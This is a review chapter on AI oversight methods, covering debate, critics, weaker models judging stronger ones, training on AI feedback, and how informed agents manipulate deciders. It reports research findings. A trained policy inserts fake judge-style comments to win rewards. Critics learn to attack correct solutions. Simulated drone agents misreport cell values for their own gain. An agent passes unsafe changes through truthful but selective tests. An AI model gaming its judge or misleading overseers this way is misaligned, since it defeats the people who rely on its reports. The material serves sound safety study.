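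Kenton and colleagues also let the AI system choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how A would behave. A judge who heard from a single consultant was as easily convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge was slightly less accurate if the consultant's choice was right and much more accurate if it was wrong. Adding an opponent therefore improves the judge's overall accuracy if the informed agent is often wrong, but reduces it if the agent hardly ever is.

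The models in both studies are now several generations old, but the difference between hidden evidence and skill still matters because it determines what a debate has to achieve. In the release example, A's advantage is hidden evidence, and verified quotations from the logs would convey most of it. Quotations wouldn't help if the engineer could already read the logs but lacked the skill to tell whether a pattern in them was dangerous.

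### A critic for a judge who sees everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge that is less skilled than the debaters. A *proposer* solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A *critic*, running the same model, decided for itself whether to agree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic.

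They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which, unlike plain accuracy, gives a low score to a judge that approves everything. For each label, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of solutions that rightly received the label, $FP$ the number that wrongly received it, and $FN$ the number that should have received it and didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 80%. Its F1 score is 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

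The table gives the change in macro-F1, in hundredths, when debate replaced consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge worked something out for itself before reaching a correct verdict, instead of just summarising what it had read.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
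| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate raised macro-F1 by about 7 to 16 points for three pairings, and the changes for the other two were not statistically significant. The first row gives a range because it covers two versions of the judge's instructions.

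Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. The study covers only five pairings, and both conditions always held or failed together, so it can't show whether either would be enough alone. Still, the critic's advantage over the judge seems a better predictor of whether debate helps than the debaters' general ability. The debating model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, but that alone didn't make debate useful.

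Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have approved. The critic's opening statement was enough to produce this gain. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, macro-F1 didn't measurably change, and in the three successful pairings, 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. A designer can therefore start with one proposal, one independent critique and one verdict, and add rounds only if a test shows a gain. Long exchanges may be worthwhile when the evidence is hidden and each turn reveals more of it.

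In the successful pairings, the judges scored within about 3 points of the critic. A designer who trusts the critic could use its verdict directly, without running a judge. The judge mainly protects against a critic that might mislead, and this experiment didn't test that protection because its critics had no goal of their own.

### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read an argument by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Roughly half started with a false general belief about the topic.

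Debate improved people's answers, raising their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate experiment. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group had 80, so few that the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could differ by chance. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. Even after the debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time, and an engineer who judged releases that poorly shouldn't overrule an agent that has been right 90% of the time.

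Judges were right more often when they were confident. Carro and colleagues pooled the answers of people who had read a debate and found that 61.3% were right. Among answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but only 28% of all answers were that confident. A system could accept the confident verdicts and test the rest or send them to a specialist.

AI judges gave mixed results. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 raised its score from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The score of the small open-weight model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already knew most of the facts, so the debates added little and could still lead them to abandon a right answer. This would also explain why the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment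 gained so much, since it couldn't have known what was in the story. Designers shouldn't assume that a cheap model can stand in for a human judge, or the reverse, so they have to test the judge that the system will actually use.

People who know less than the system also tend to defer to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had people answer difficult two-option questions with the help of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could talk with it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw arguments for both answers reached 73%, still below the model alone. In a larger experiment with a stronger model, people became more confident in its answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. So a judge's growing confidence doesn't prove that the judge has checked anything.

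### Rhetoric and speaking order

If judges respond to style as well as evidence, the debater with the better style gains unearned authority. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with 369 people, each of whom read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: repeating an early framing of the case, reasoning with fallacies, using professional jargon or writing at greater length. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

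The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which device a designer should worry about most.

The figure may be too high for ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the side with the device and none moved away. Only one side at a time used a device, and the effects might cancel out if two equally skilled debaters both used them. The figure may also be too low for a capable system, because the devices followed fixed recipes and such a system could adapt its style to a judge it knows well.

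Only 30% of people could say afterwards which side had used a device. Of those who could, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of everyone else. People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to look at physical evidence would be easy to try, but these results don't prove it would help, since careful readers may do it anyway.

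Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier. Carro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with an AI judge, which favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns. A designer can avoid the question by having both agents write each round at the same time and showing an AI judge the debate in both orders.

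The same 2025 study found that when a model argued against its own view, its arguments received higher ratings for quality, particularly clarity and relevance, but won fewer debates. A judge's instructions therefore shouldn't reward polish.

### Juries

One way to address the weaknesses of a single judge is to use several. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes among judges, with more weight for those who do better on independent tests. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that dishonest debaters could exploit a judge's systematic errors and that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

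A jury helps less when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 58% of the time, about the level people reached in the debate experiment. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of nine such judges would be right 69% of the time. Now suppose one debater uses a rhetorical device that lowers every judge's accuracy by 8.6 points, to 49.4%. Adding judges then makes the majority slightly less accurate. A jury protects against a trick only if the trick fails on enough of its members, so they need to differ in what persuades them. For example, one member could see only the verified quotations and not the arguments around them.

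Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. With human judges, a simple vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by each judge's stated confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Before the debate, the two methods were right 43.1% and 45.8% of the time. Weighting by confidence is therefore reasonable, but its lead over a simple vote is only about two decisions out of 72. Letting the human judges discuss the case before deciding did not improve accuracy.

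For AI judges, no voting method significantly improved accuracy, and seven judges did no better than three. The effect of discussion depended on which models were on the panel. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 11.1% of the time, and those who were wrong switched to the right answer 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

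The judges on the mixed panels also had different personas in their instructions, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models or of personas made the difference. The researchers told each judge in both kinds of panel to start from a true or a false belief, which makes the setting rather artificial. Still, copies of one model make a poor jury for the same reason they make a poor panel of voters.

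### When to use debate

A designer can go through these questions in order and stop at the first one that rules debate out:

1. **Is there a more direct way to settle the question?** If a program can fetch the record, or the judge can read all the evidence, that is cheaper and usually more accurate.
2. **Does A's opponent have the same evidence as A?** If it doesn't, A can say anything about the logs, and the designer should first give another agent access to them.
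3. **Can a program verify what the debaters quote?** It should also show the lines around each quotation, since a genuine line can mislead when it stands alone.
4. **Is the critic better than the judge at recognising wrong answers?** The designer can find out by having both label the same past cases, with safe and unsafe releases scored separately.
5. **Does the judge check claims?** The designer can plant some false objections in the test cases. A judge that accepts them is repeating the critic.
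6. **Does debate beat the simpler options on those cases?** These are the judge alone, the judge with a single critique, and following A without any judge.
7. **Is there a safe default when the judge can't decide?** In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities, so they could report low confidence when a debate was confusing or undecidable. The system needs a rule for such cases, such as holding the release.

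If debate passes, the agents should commit to their answers in advance, write under the same word limit and take their turns simultaneously.

The dispute about the old file format fails the first question, because a search of the logs settles it in minutes. Debate would suit a different dispute about the same release. Suppose the logs show memory use rising slowly, and A believes the change will make this growth cause a crash within a week. No search can confirm that, and the engineer can't read a month of logs. A second agent with the same logs could argue that the growth levels off every night, and the engineer would then only have to check the logs for a few nights.

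## Weaker AI systems that supervise stronger ones

In the debate about memory use, the engineer knows less than the agents about one release. A designer can also put a generally less capable system in charge. Suppose the team replaces agent A with a newer model and has an older model grade its verdicts. The older model then has authority over an agent that is right more often.

### Why a designer would choose the weaker model

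One reason to use a weaker model as the supervisor is that a model grading its own work is likely to repeat the mistakes it made while doing it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites studies in which models rated their own answers more favourably than those of other models. An older model also has a longer record. If it has reviewed releases for a year, the team knows which faults it tends to miss, but nobody knows that yet about a model that came out last week. Smaller models cost less to run, which matters when the judge has to read thousands of answers. According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026), developers often prefer small models trained for judging to large general ones because the small ones judge better and are less prone to common biases.

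Giving the weaker system the final say reduces accuracy. Suppose B, which is right 70% of the time, supervises A, which is right 90% of the time, and B's verdict prevails whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, B overturns almost four correct verdicts for each mistake it corrects.

B helps much more if its objection only triggers a check, such as a search of the logs. The system then checks the 34% of releases on which A and B disagree. If the check always finds the right answer, the system catches 7 of the 10 mistakes that A makes in every 100 releases and is right 97% of the time. But if the errors of A and B had a correlation of 0.39, the average among the nine judges in Kohli's study, B would catch fewer than 2 of the 10.

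### Training on AI feedback

A judge has much more authority when developers use its verdicts to train another model, because the verdicts then shape every answer that model gives later. The usual name for this is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF:

1. The model in training, called the *policy*, writes several answers to a question.
2. The judge reads each answer and gives a verdict, which a program turns into a number, the *reward*.
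3. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers like the highly rewarded ones become more likely.
4. The process repeats many times with new questions, usually with the same judge.

In the Google DeepMind blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to train each new generation of models on the current generation's verdicts, because many tasks have no answer key and people can't read millions of tokens of an agent's work each time it attempts one.

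The reward measures whether an answer convinced the judge, not whether it is right. Suppose the policy can solve maths problems in two styles. Careful solutions are right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so their average reward is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.72$. Confident solutions that skip steps are right 60% of the time, but the judge can't follow them and accepts 85% of them, right or wrong. Training then moves the policy toward the confident style, and the reward rises from 0.72 to 0.85 while accuracy falls from 70% to 60%.

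This is *reward hacking*, which means learning to score well with the judge without doing the task better. It doesn't require any intention to deceive, because the algorithm reinforces whatever the judge accepts. A judge that knows less accepts more wrong answers, so training reinforces more of them. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning rather than only withholding a reward.

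### Training with a critic

Debate can improve a weaker judge's individual verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the blog post, tested whether it can also reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to exploit the judge's mistakes. The policy, the model being trained, was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout training. The policy trained on competition-style maths problems, and the researchers used the known answers to measure its accuracy but not to reward it. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

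The same policy learned to play two roles:

1. The *generator* writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The *critic* reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

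The generator and the critic each reason in private first, and the judge sees only what they write afterward. After training, the developer needs only the generator's solutions and can drop the critic.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training on the true answers, which served as an approximate upper limit.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set |
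|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The paper reports that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the distance between the judge alone and the true answers, so the calculation is

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45.$$

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the accuracy the policy reached with the judge alone and the accuracy it reached with an answer key, an improvement of about two percentage points. The 45% figure is uncertain because the answer-key accuracy comes from a single training run. If another run with the answer key had peaked one percentage point higher, the same improvement would have been 37% of the gap.

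### Why a stable judge matters more than the peak

What happened after the peak is more important. Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC. It applies the formula for correlated errors to the judge's verdicts and the truth. If a share $c$ of the solutions are correct, the judge accepts a share $a$, and a share $b$ are both correct and accepted, then

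$$\text{MCC} = \frac{b - ac}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,c(1-c)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 90 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 85 of these and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 90% of the time, the same as if it had accepted everything, but its MCC is only $0.04/0.09 = 0.44$.

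Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

The researchers could locate the peak in accuracy only because they had the correct answers. Developers usually lack these on tasks that need an AI judge, and the rising reward makes further training look worthwhile. A method whose accuracy holds steady is therefore safer than one whose accuracy peaks somewhat higher and then collapses, because developers don't have to guess when to stop training.

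Without a critic, the policy also learned to insert comments in its solutions written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy didn't develop these habits, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

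When the policy was trained on only a fifth of the problems, its ability to win the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may be similar across questions, while a mathematical method helps with only some problems. Even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the policy's answers to many others.

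Simpler remedies did worse. When the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, reward hacking set in faster. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. In early trials, using a critic that wasn't trained alongside the generator worked no better than using none.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Reward hacking then began sooner, but letting the generator answer the critique restored accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic. This extra turn showed no benefit in early trials with the normal judge. A designer with a very weak judge might therefore try a rebuttal, even though rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments without training.

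Debate training needed more steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the generator and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. The results also come from maths problems with definite answers. On questions of taste or judgment, a weak judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

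### Why the critiques had to be short

In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the generator writes, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the generator learns nothing useful.

The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critiques that ran over. Accuracy was stable across all three limits, but at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. A limit can also prevent the critic from fully explaining a subtle error, which can take more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them.

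One version of the critic's instructions was to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and another was to make the strongest case against them. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did with either version, because it got no reward for agreeing. An agent's reward is therefore a better guide to its behaviour after training than its instructions are.

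Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, as long as the generator's solutions improve. That is reasonable in training because nobody uses the critiques afterwards. In a live dispute about a release, the critique influences the decision, so a critic that has learned to object to everything would be a bad choice.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a study from earlier in 2026 by Wells and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, in a similar game with easier maths problems and a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate in that study too. But the critic learned to attack solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

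Kenton and colleagues point out that, before training, Qwen3-30B could already solve most of these problems and judge solutions to them. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained still had to learn both the maths and how to criticise it. This difference may explain the different outcomes, but the studies also used different models and rules, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. A generator can improve while its judge gets worse, so a team that trains this way should keep some problems with known answers and track separately how often the judge accepts wrong solutions and how often it rejects right ones.

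### How the capability gap affects oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight falls as the system under supervision becomes more capable than its overseer. They measured general capability by a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The capability gap is the difference between two ratings. Elo ratings come from chess, and they imply that a player rated $E_1$ beats a player rated $E_2$ with probability

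$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

A model rated 400 points below another would therefore win about one comparison in eleven.

A model can be good at answering questions without being good at oversight, so Engels and colleagues had models play four games against each other and rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent. They worked out how these ratings rise with general capability, then used this to estimate how likely an overseer is to succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead of it in general capability.

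| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognise that a program contains a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in Debate does little better than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time, even though Debate's estimate is much higher than the others. At larger gaps, Debate's estimate levels off at about 50%, while the others fall further.

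The figures already include help from intermediate models. The overseer first vets a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Suppose an overseer has a 50% chance against a system 400 points above it and a 76% chance against one 200 points above it. If the middle system would also have a 76% chance against the top one, two steps succeed with probability $0.76^2 = 0.58$, compared with 0.50 for one large step. But every step has to succeed, so adding steps eventually stops helping. Engels and colleagues used whatever number of steps gave the best result.

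The direction of the effect is more credible than the exact percentages, which are a poor basis for planning. The models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a gap of 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated. The opponents were also following instructions to play an adversary, and they are much weaker than current models.

We also don't know whether the ability gap between judge and policy matters more than the judge's own ability. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' capability made hardly any difference. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, within one family of models, reward hacking came faster with weaker judges. The paper also describes an earlier study in which the judge's size mattered most, even when the judge was already much larger than the policy. If only the gap mattered, an unchanged judge that works well today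 would become unsafe as the policy improved, which wouldn't happen if only the judge's ability mattered. Until this is settled, a team should retest the judge whenever the policy changes.

### How many human labels a weak judge saves

Teams also use older models to test new ones, because an older model can grade 50,000 verdicts overnight. Trusting these grades can lead a team to rank a worse agent above a better one. Suppose an older model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. Two new agents get all of those right, and the first gets another 5% of the questions right while the second gets another 10%. If the team uses the older model's answers as the answer key, each of these extra right answers counts as a mistake, and each wrong answer the agents share with the older model counts as correct. The agent with 85% accuracy then scores 95%, and the agent with 90% accuracy scores 90%.

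Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the new models are right on everything the judge gets right. Real models don't meet this condition perfectly, but the judge still distorts their ranking. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the MMLU exam questions correctly. When its answers served as the key for grading the ten best models on that test, their ranking changed considerably.

A team can correct the bias with a few human labels. Let $s$ be 1 if a verdict is truly right and 0 if it isn't, and let $\tilde s$ be the judge's grade for the same verdict. With $n$ verdicts that have both a human label and a grade, and $N$ more that have only a grade, the corrected estimate of the agent's accuracy is

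$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j).$$

The first term is the average grade, and the second is the judge's average error on the labelled cases. A refined version gives the judge's grades less weight when they are unreliable. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat that version if the labelled cases are a random sample. Even with unlimited grades, it makes each human label worth at most

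$$\frac{1}{1 - \text{MCC}^2}$$

labels. The judge from the earlier example, with 90% correct verdicts and an MCC of 0.44, makes each label worth about 1.25. The team would still need about 400 labelled releases for the precision of 500.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that if the judge's grades are right no more often than the agent's answers, $\text{MCC}^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half. This limit is less surprising given that such a judge is no more accurate than one that approves every answer. If A is right 90% of the time, approving everything it does gives 90% correct grades.

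The limit rises as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent it grades, each human label can be worth up to four labels used without a judge. In Dorner and colleagues' main tests, a label was never worth more than two unless the judge was much stronger than the model it graded, and it was often worth much less.

The proof applies when grading is about as hard as the task itself. If A has to name the exact log lines behind its verdict, an older model may be far better at confirming them than at finding them, and could save many more labels. But the correction may not carry over from one agent to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for a single model. A team that replaces A should therefore label some of the new model's verdicts rather than reuse the old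 correction.

### Letting the stronger system supervise

These results are a good reason to use the most capable model available as the judge. It would reject fewer right answers, probably delay reward hacking, and save more human labels. A weak judge chosen to guard against bad goals could even help to produce them in the policy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a policy that often earns rewards by getting around what its users meant could come to act as though the ends justify the means.

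The reply is that competence doesn't show whose goals a system serves. A's record of 90% is little evidence of how it would grade its own successor, or a rival that might replace it. An older model's long record is only weak evidence about its goals, but the newest model has no long record at all.

Watching the stronger system closely may not make up for this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that strong enough training will exploit any fixed source of reward, no matter how intelligent that source is. If they are right, a stronger judge wouldn't end reward hacking either.

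The designer can use the stronger system's ability without giving it the final decision. For the software release, the new A could write the review, and a second strong model with the same logs could write a critique of at most 100 words. The older model would then check the disputed claim against the log lines that the review and critique cite. It couldn't overturn A's verdict alone, but if it objected, the release would go to an engineer.

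Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect that people in such a system would still design the rules, audit the results and revise the rules, but not grade each answer. As with unanimous votes, audits have to include a sample of the cases the older model approved.

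## How an informed agent can manipulate the decision

Even in that arrangement, A chooses which log lines its review cites. If A wants the release approved, it can cite ten harmless lines and leave out the one that matters. Unless the critic finds that line, the older model will confirm that everything in the review is true. *Manipulation* means using or withholding what one knows to move a decision toward one's own goal and away from the decider's, even if every statement made is true.

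### True reports that mislead

Suppose 30% of proposed changes are safe, and an arbiter approves a change if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without further information, the arbiter rejects everything and is right 70% of the time. A knows from the logs which changes are safe, but its instructions reward approvals, and it chooses the test whose result the arbiter sees. It picks a test that every safe change passes, along with three in seven of the unsafe ones:

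| Out of 100 changes | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 30 | 30 |
| Failed | 0 | 40 |

A change that passed is 50% likely to be safe, so the arbiter approves all 60, including 30 unsafe ones. Rejecting them all would be wrong just as often. The arbiter is right about 70 of the 100 changes, the same as without A, so only A benefits from its information. This can happen even when "passed" is true and the arbiter knows exactly how weak the test is.

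The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced this model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), with a prosecutor and a judge in place of A and the arbiter. If a share $p$ of changes is safe and the arbiter demands a probability of at least $t$, the largest share of unsafe changes that A can let through is

$$m = \frac{p\,(1-t)}{(1-p)\,t}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $t = 0.5$, this is 3/7. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the informed agent can say anything once it has seen the evidence. Here it must follow a reporting rule that the arbiter knows, which is a fair description of a model with fixed weights and instructions. An arbiter that didn't know the rule and took "passed" at face value would do worse, because A could then pass everything. Delegating to A would be justified if its goals were close enough to the arbiter's, but the goals of an agent that wants every change approved are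 much too different.

Reports often cover several questions at once. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an agent that reports on a list of yes-or-no facts and wants the decider to answer "yes" to as many as possible. If the facts are independent and the agent manipulates as well as it can, the decider again learns nothing of value. If the facts are linked, the decider can become more accurate, but by at most half the distance to 100%, so a decider that starts at 70% would reach 85% at most.

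### Agents with something to gain

Huang and colleagues tested whether language-model agents distort information when it benefits them. Two simulated drones explored a grid whose cells were worth between −1 and 2 points, and only the first drone could see the map. In each round, the first drone received four target cells and told the second what each was worth. The second drone chose a cell, and then the first took one of those left. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

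The first drone misreported 72 of 128 values (56%) across eight runs, with rates from 37.5% to 75% per run. In the first round of one run, it reported a cell worth 2 as worth 0 and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone chose the overrated cell, and the first took the better one. The team scored 3 points. Honest reports would have swapped the drones' cells but produced the same total, so the misreporting would not have been visible in the team's score.

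Some of the false reports may have been mistakes. The experiment had no comparison group in which the first drone had nothing to gain, and later in the same run that drone described a cell worth −1 as worth 1, which could have lost the team points. Still, the result gives designers a reason to be careful about how they credit agents. If A gets credit for faults that B misses, A has an incentive to withhold hints from B, even though both share the goal of reaching the right verdict.

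An agent can also exploit what it knows about the other side's limits. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, a supplier and a purchaser bargained for up to ten rounds over goods that cost the supplier $40 and for which the purchaser could pay up to $120. The researchers varied what the supplier knew about the purchaser:

- nothing
- a hint that the purchase was urgent
- certainty that it was urgent and that no other supplier existed
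- all of this and the $120 ceiling

The supplier got its largest share of the $80 between the two limits when it knew the ceiling. That share was 56%, or a price of about $85. In a second version, with limits of $70 and $150, its largest share was 68%. Smaller advantages had no consistent effect. A hint of urgency slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first version and raised it in the second. Certainty about the urgency made agreement almost impossible in the second version. Each condition had only three runs, so part of this is probably noise.

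The arbiter's approval threshold similarly limits A. A could get three in seven unsafe changes approved only because it knew that the arbiter approves a change once it is 50% likely to be safe. If the arbiter requires 80%, A can get only 3 in 28 approved, and the arbiter is right 92.5% of the time instead of 70%. The arbiter therefore benefits from requiring more certainty than it needs, as long as it keeps to the rule, which is easier for a program than for a person.

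Keeping the threshold secret can work just as well. Suppose A thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 50% or 80%. A test designed for 50% would win approval for 60 changes if the threshold is 50% and none if it is 80%, an average of 30. A test designed for 80% would win approval for an average of 37.5 changes under either threshold, so A chooses the stricter test.

### Titles and status

Agents can also gain influence without knowing more than the others. Huang and colleagues had five agents handle a medical case in sequence. The second agent worked out the treatment that clinical guidelines recommend. The third, playing a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a wrong treatment. The fourth checked for allergies and dosing errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

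The final plan followed the clinician in 0 of 10 runs, but in 10 of 10 when the last two agents' instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, even though the same instructions included a warning that authorities can be wrong. Such a complete reversal is probably specific to this set-up, because the fourth agent's instructions limited it to procedural checks and left it little room to object. But the result shows that an extra checking step offers no protection if the checker defers to the author of the plan.

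Some titles make an agent more persuasive than others. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had an agent labelled "General Public" discuss which of two texts was better with an agent that had one of nine titles. On one set of 80 comparisons with GPT-4o, agreement with the titled agent's first verdict rose by about 2 percentage points on average for titles of formal office, such as "Judge", and by about 8 points for titles that suggest expertise, such as "Specialist", or personal respect, such as "Mentor". Discussion alone can bring agents closer together, so the difference between titles is better evidence of their influence than the rise itself.

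The agents with titles gained influence mainly by holding their positions while the other agent adjusted, and they gained none when they stayed neutral. The designer therefore shouldn't treat an agent's firmness as a sign of knowledge.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave agents unequal roles, such as school principal and teacher, and had one try to change the other's mind. The table shows how often GPT-5 judged that the persuader had succeeded. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's judgments about 80% of the time.

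| Model | Lower-status persuader | Higher-status persuader | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.4% | 28.1% | 4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.7% | 22.5% | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.2% | 28.3% | 4.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 22.3% | 25.6% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 |

Larger models were less influenced by another agent's status than smaller ones of the same family, but all were influenced to some degree. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of unsafe requests from a higher-status agent, compared with 5.2% from a lower-status one. All these models are now old, and the trend suggests that the effect is smaller in current ones, though it may not have disappeared.

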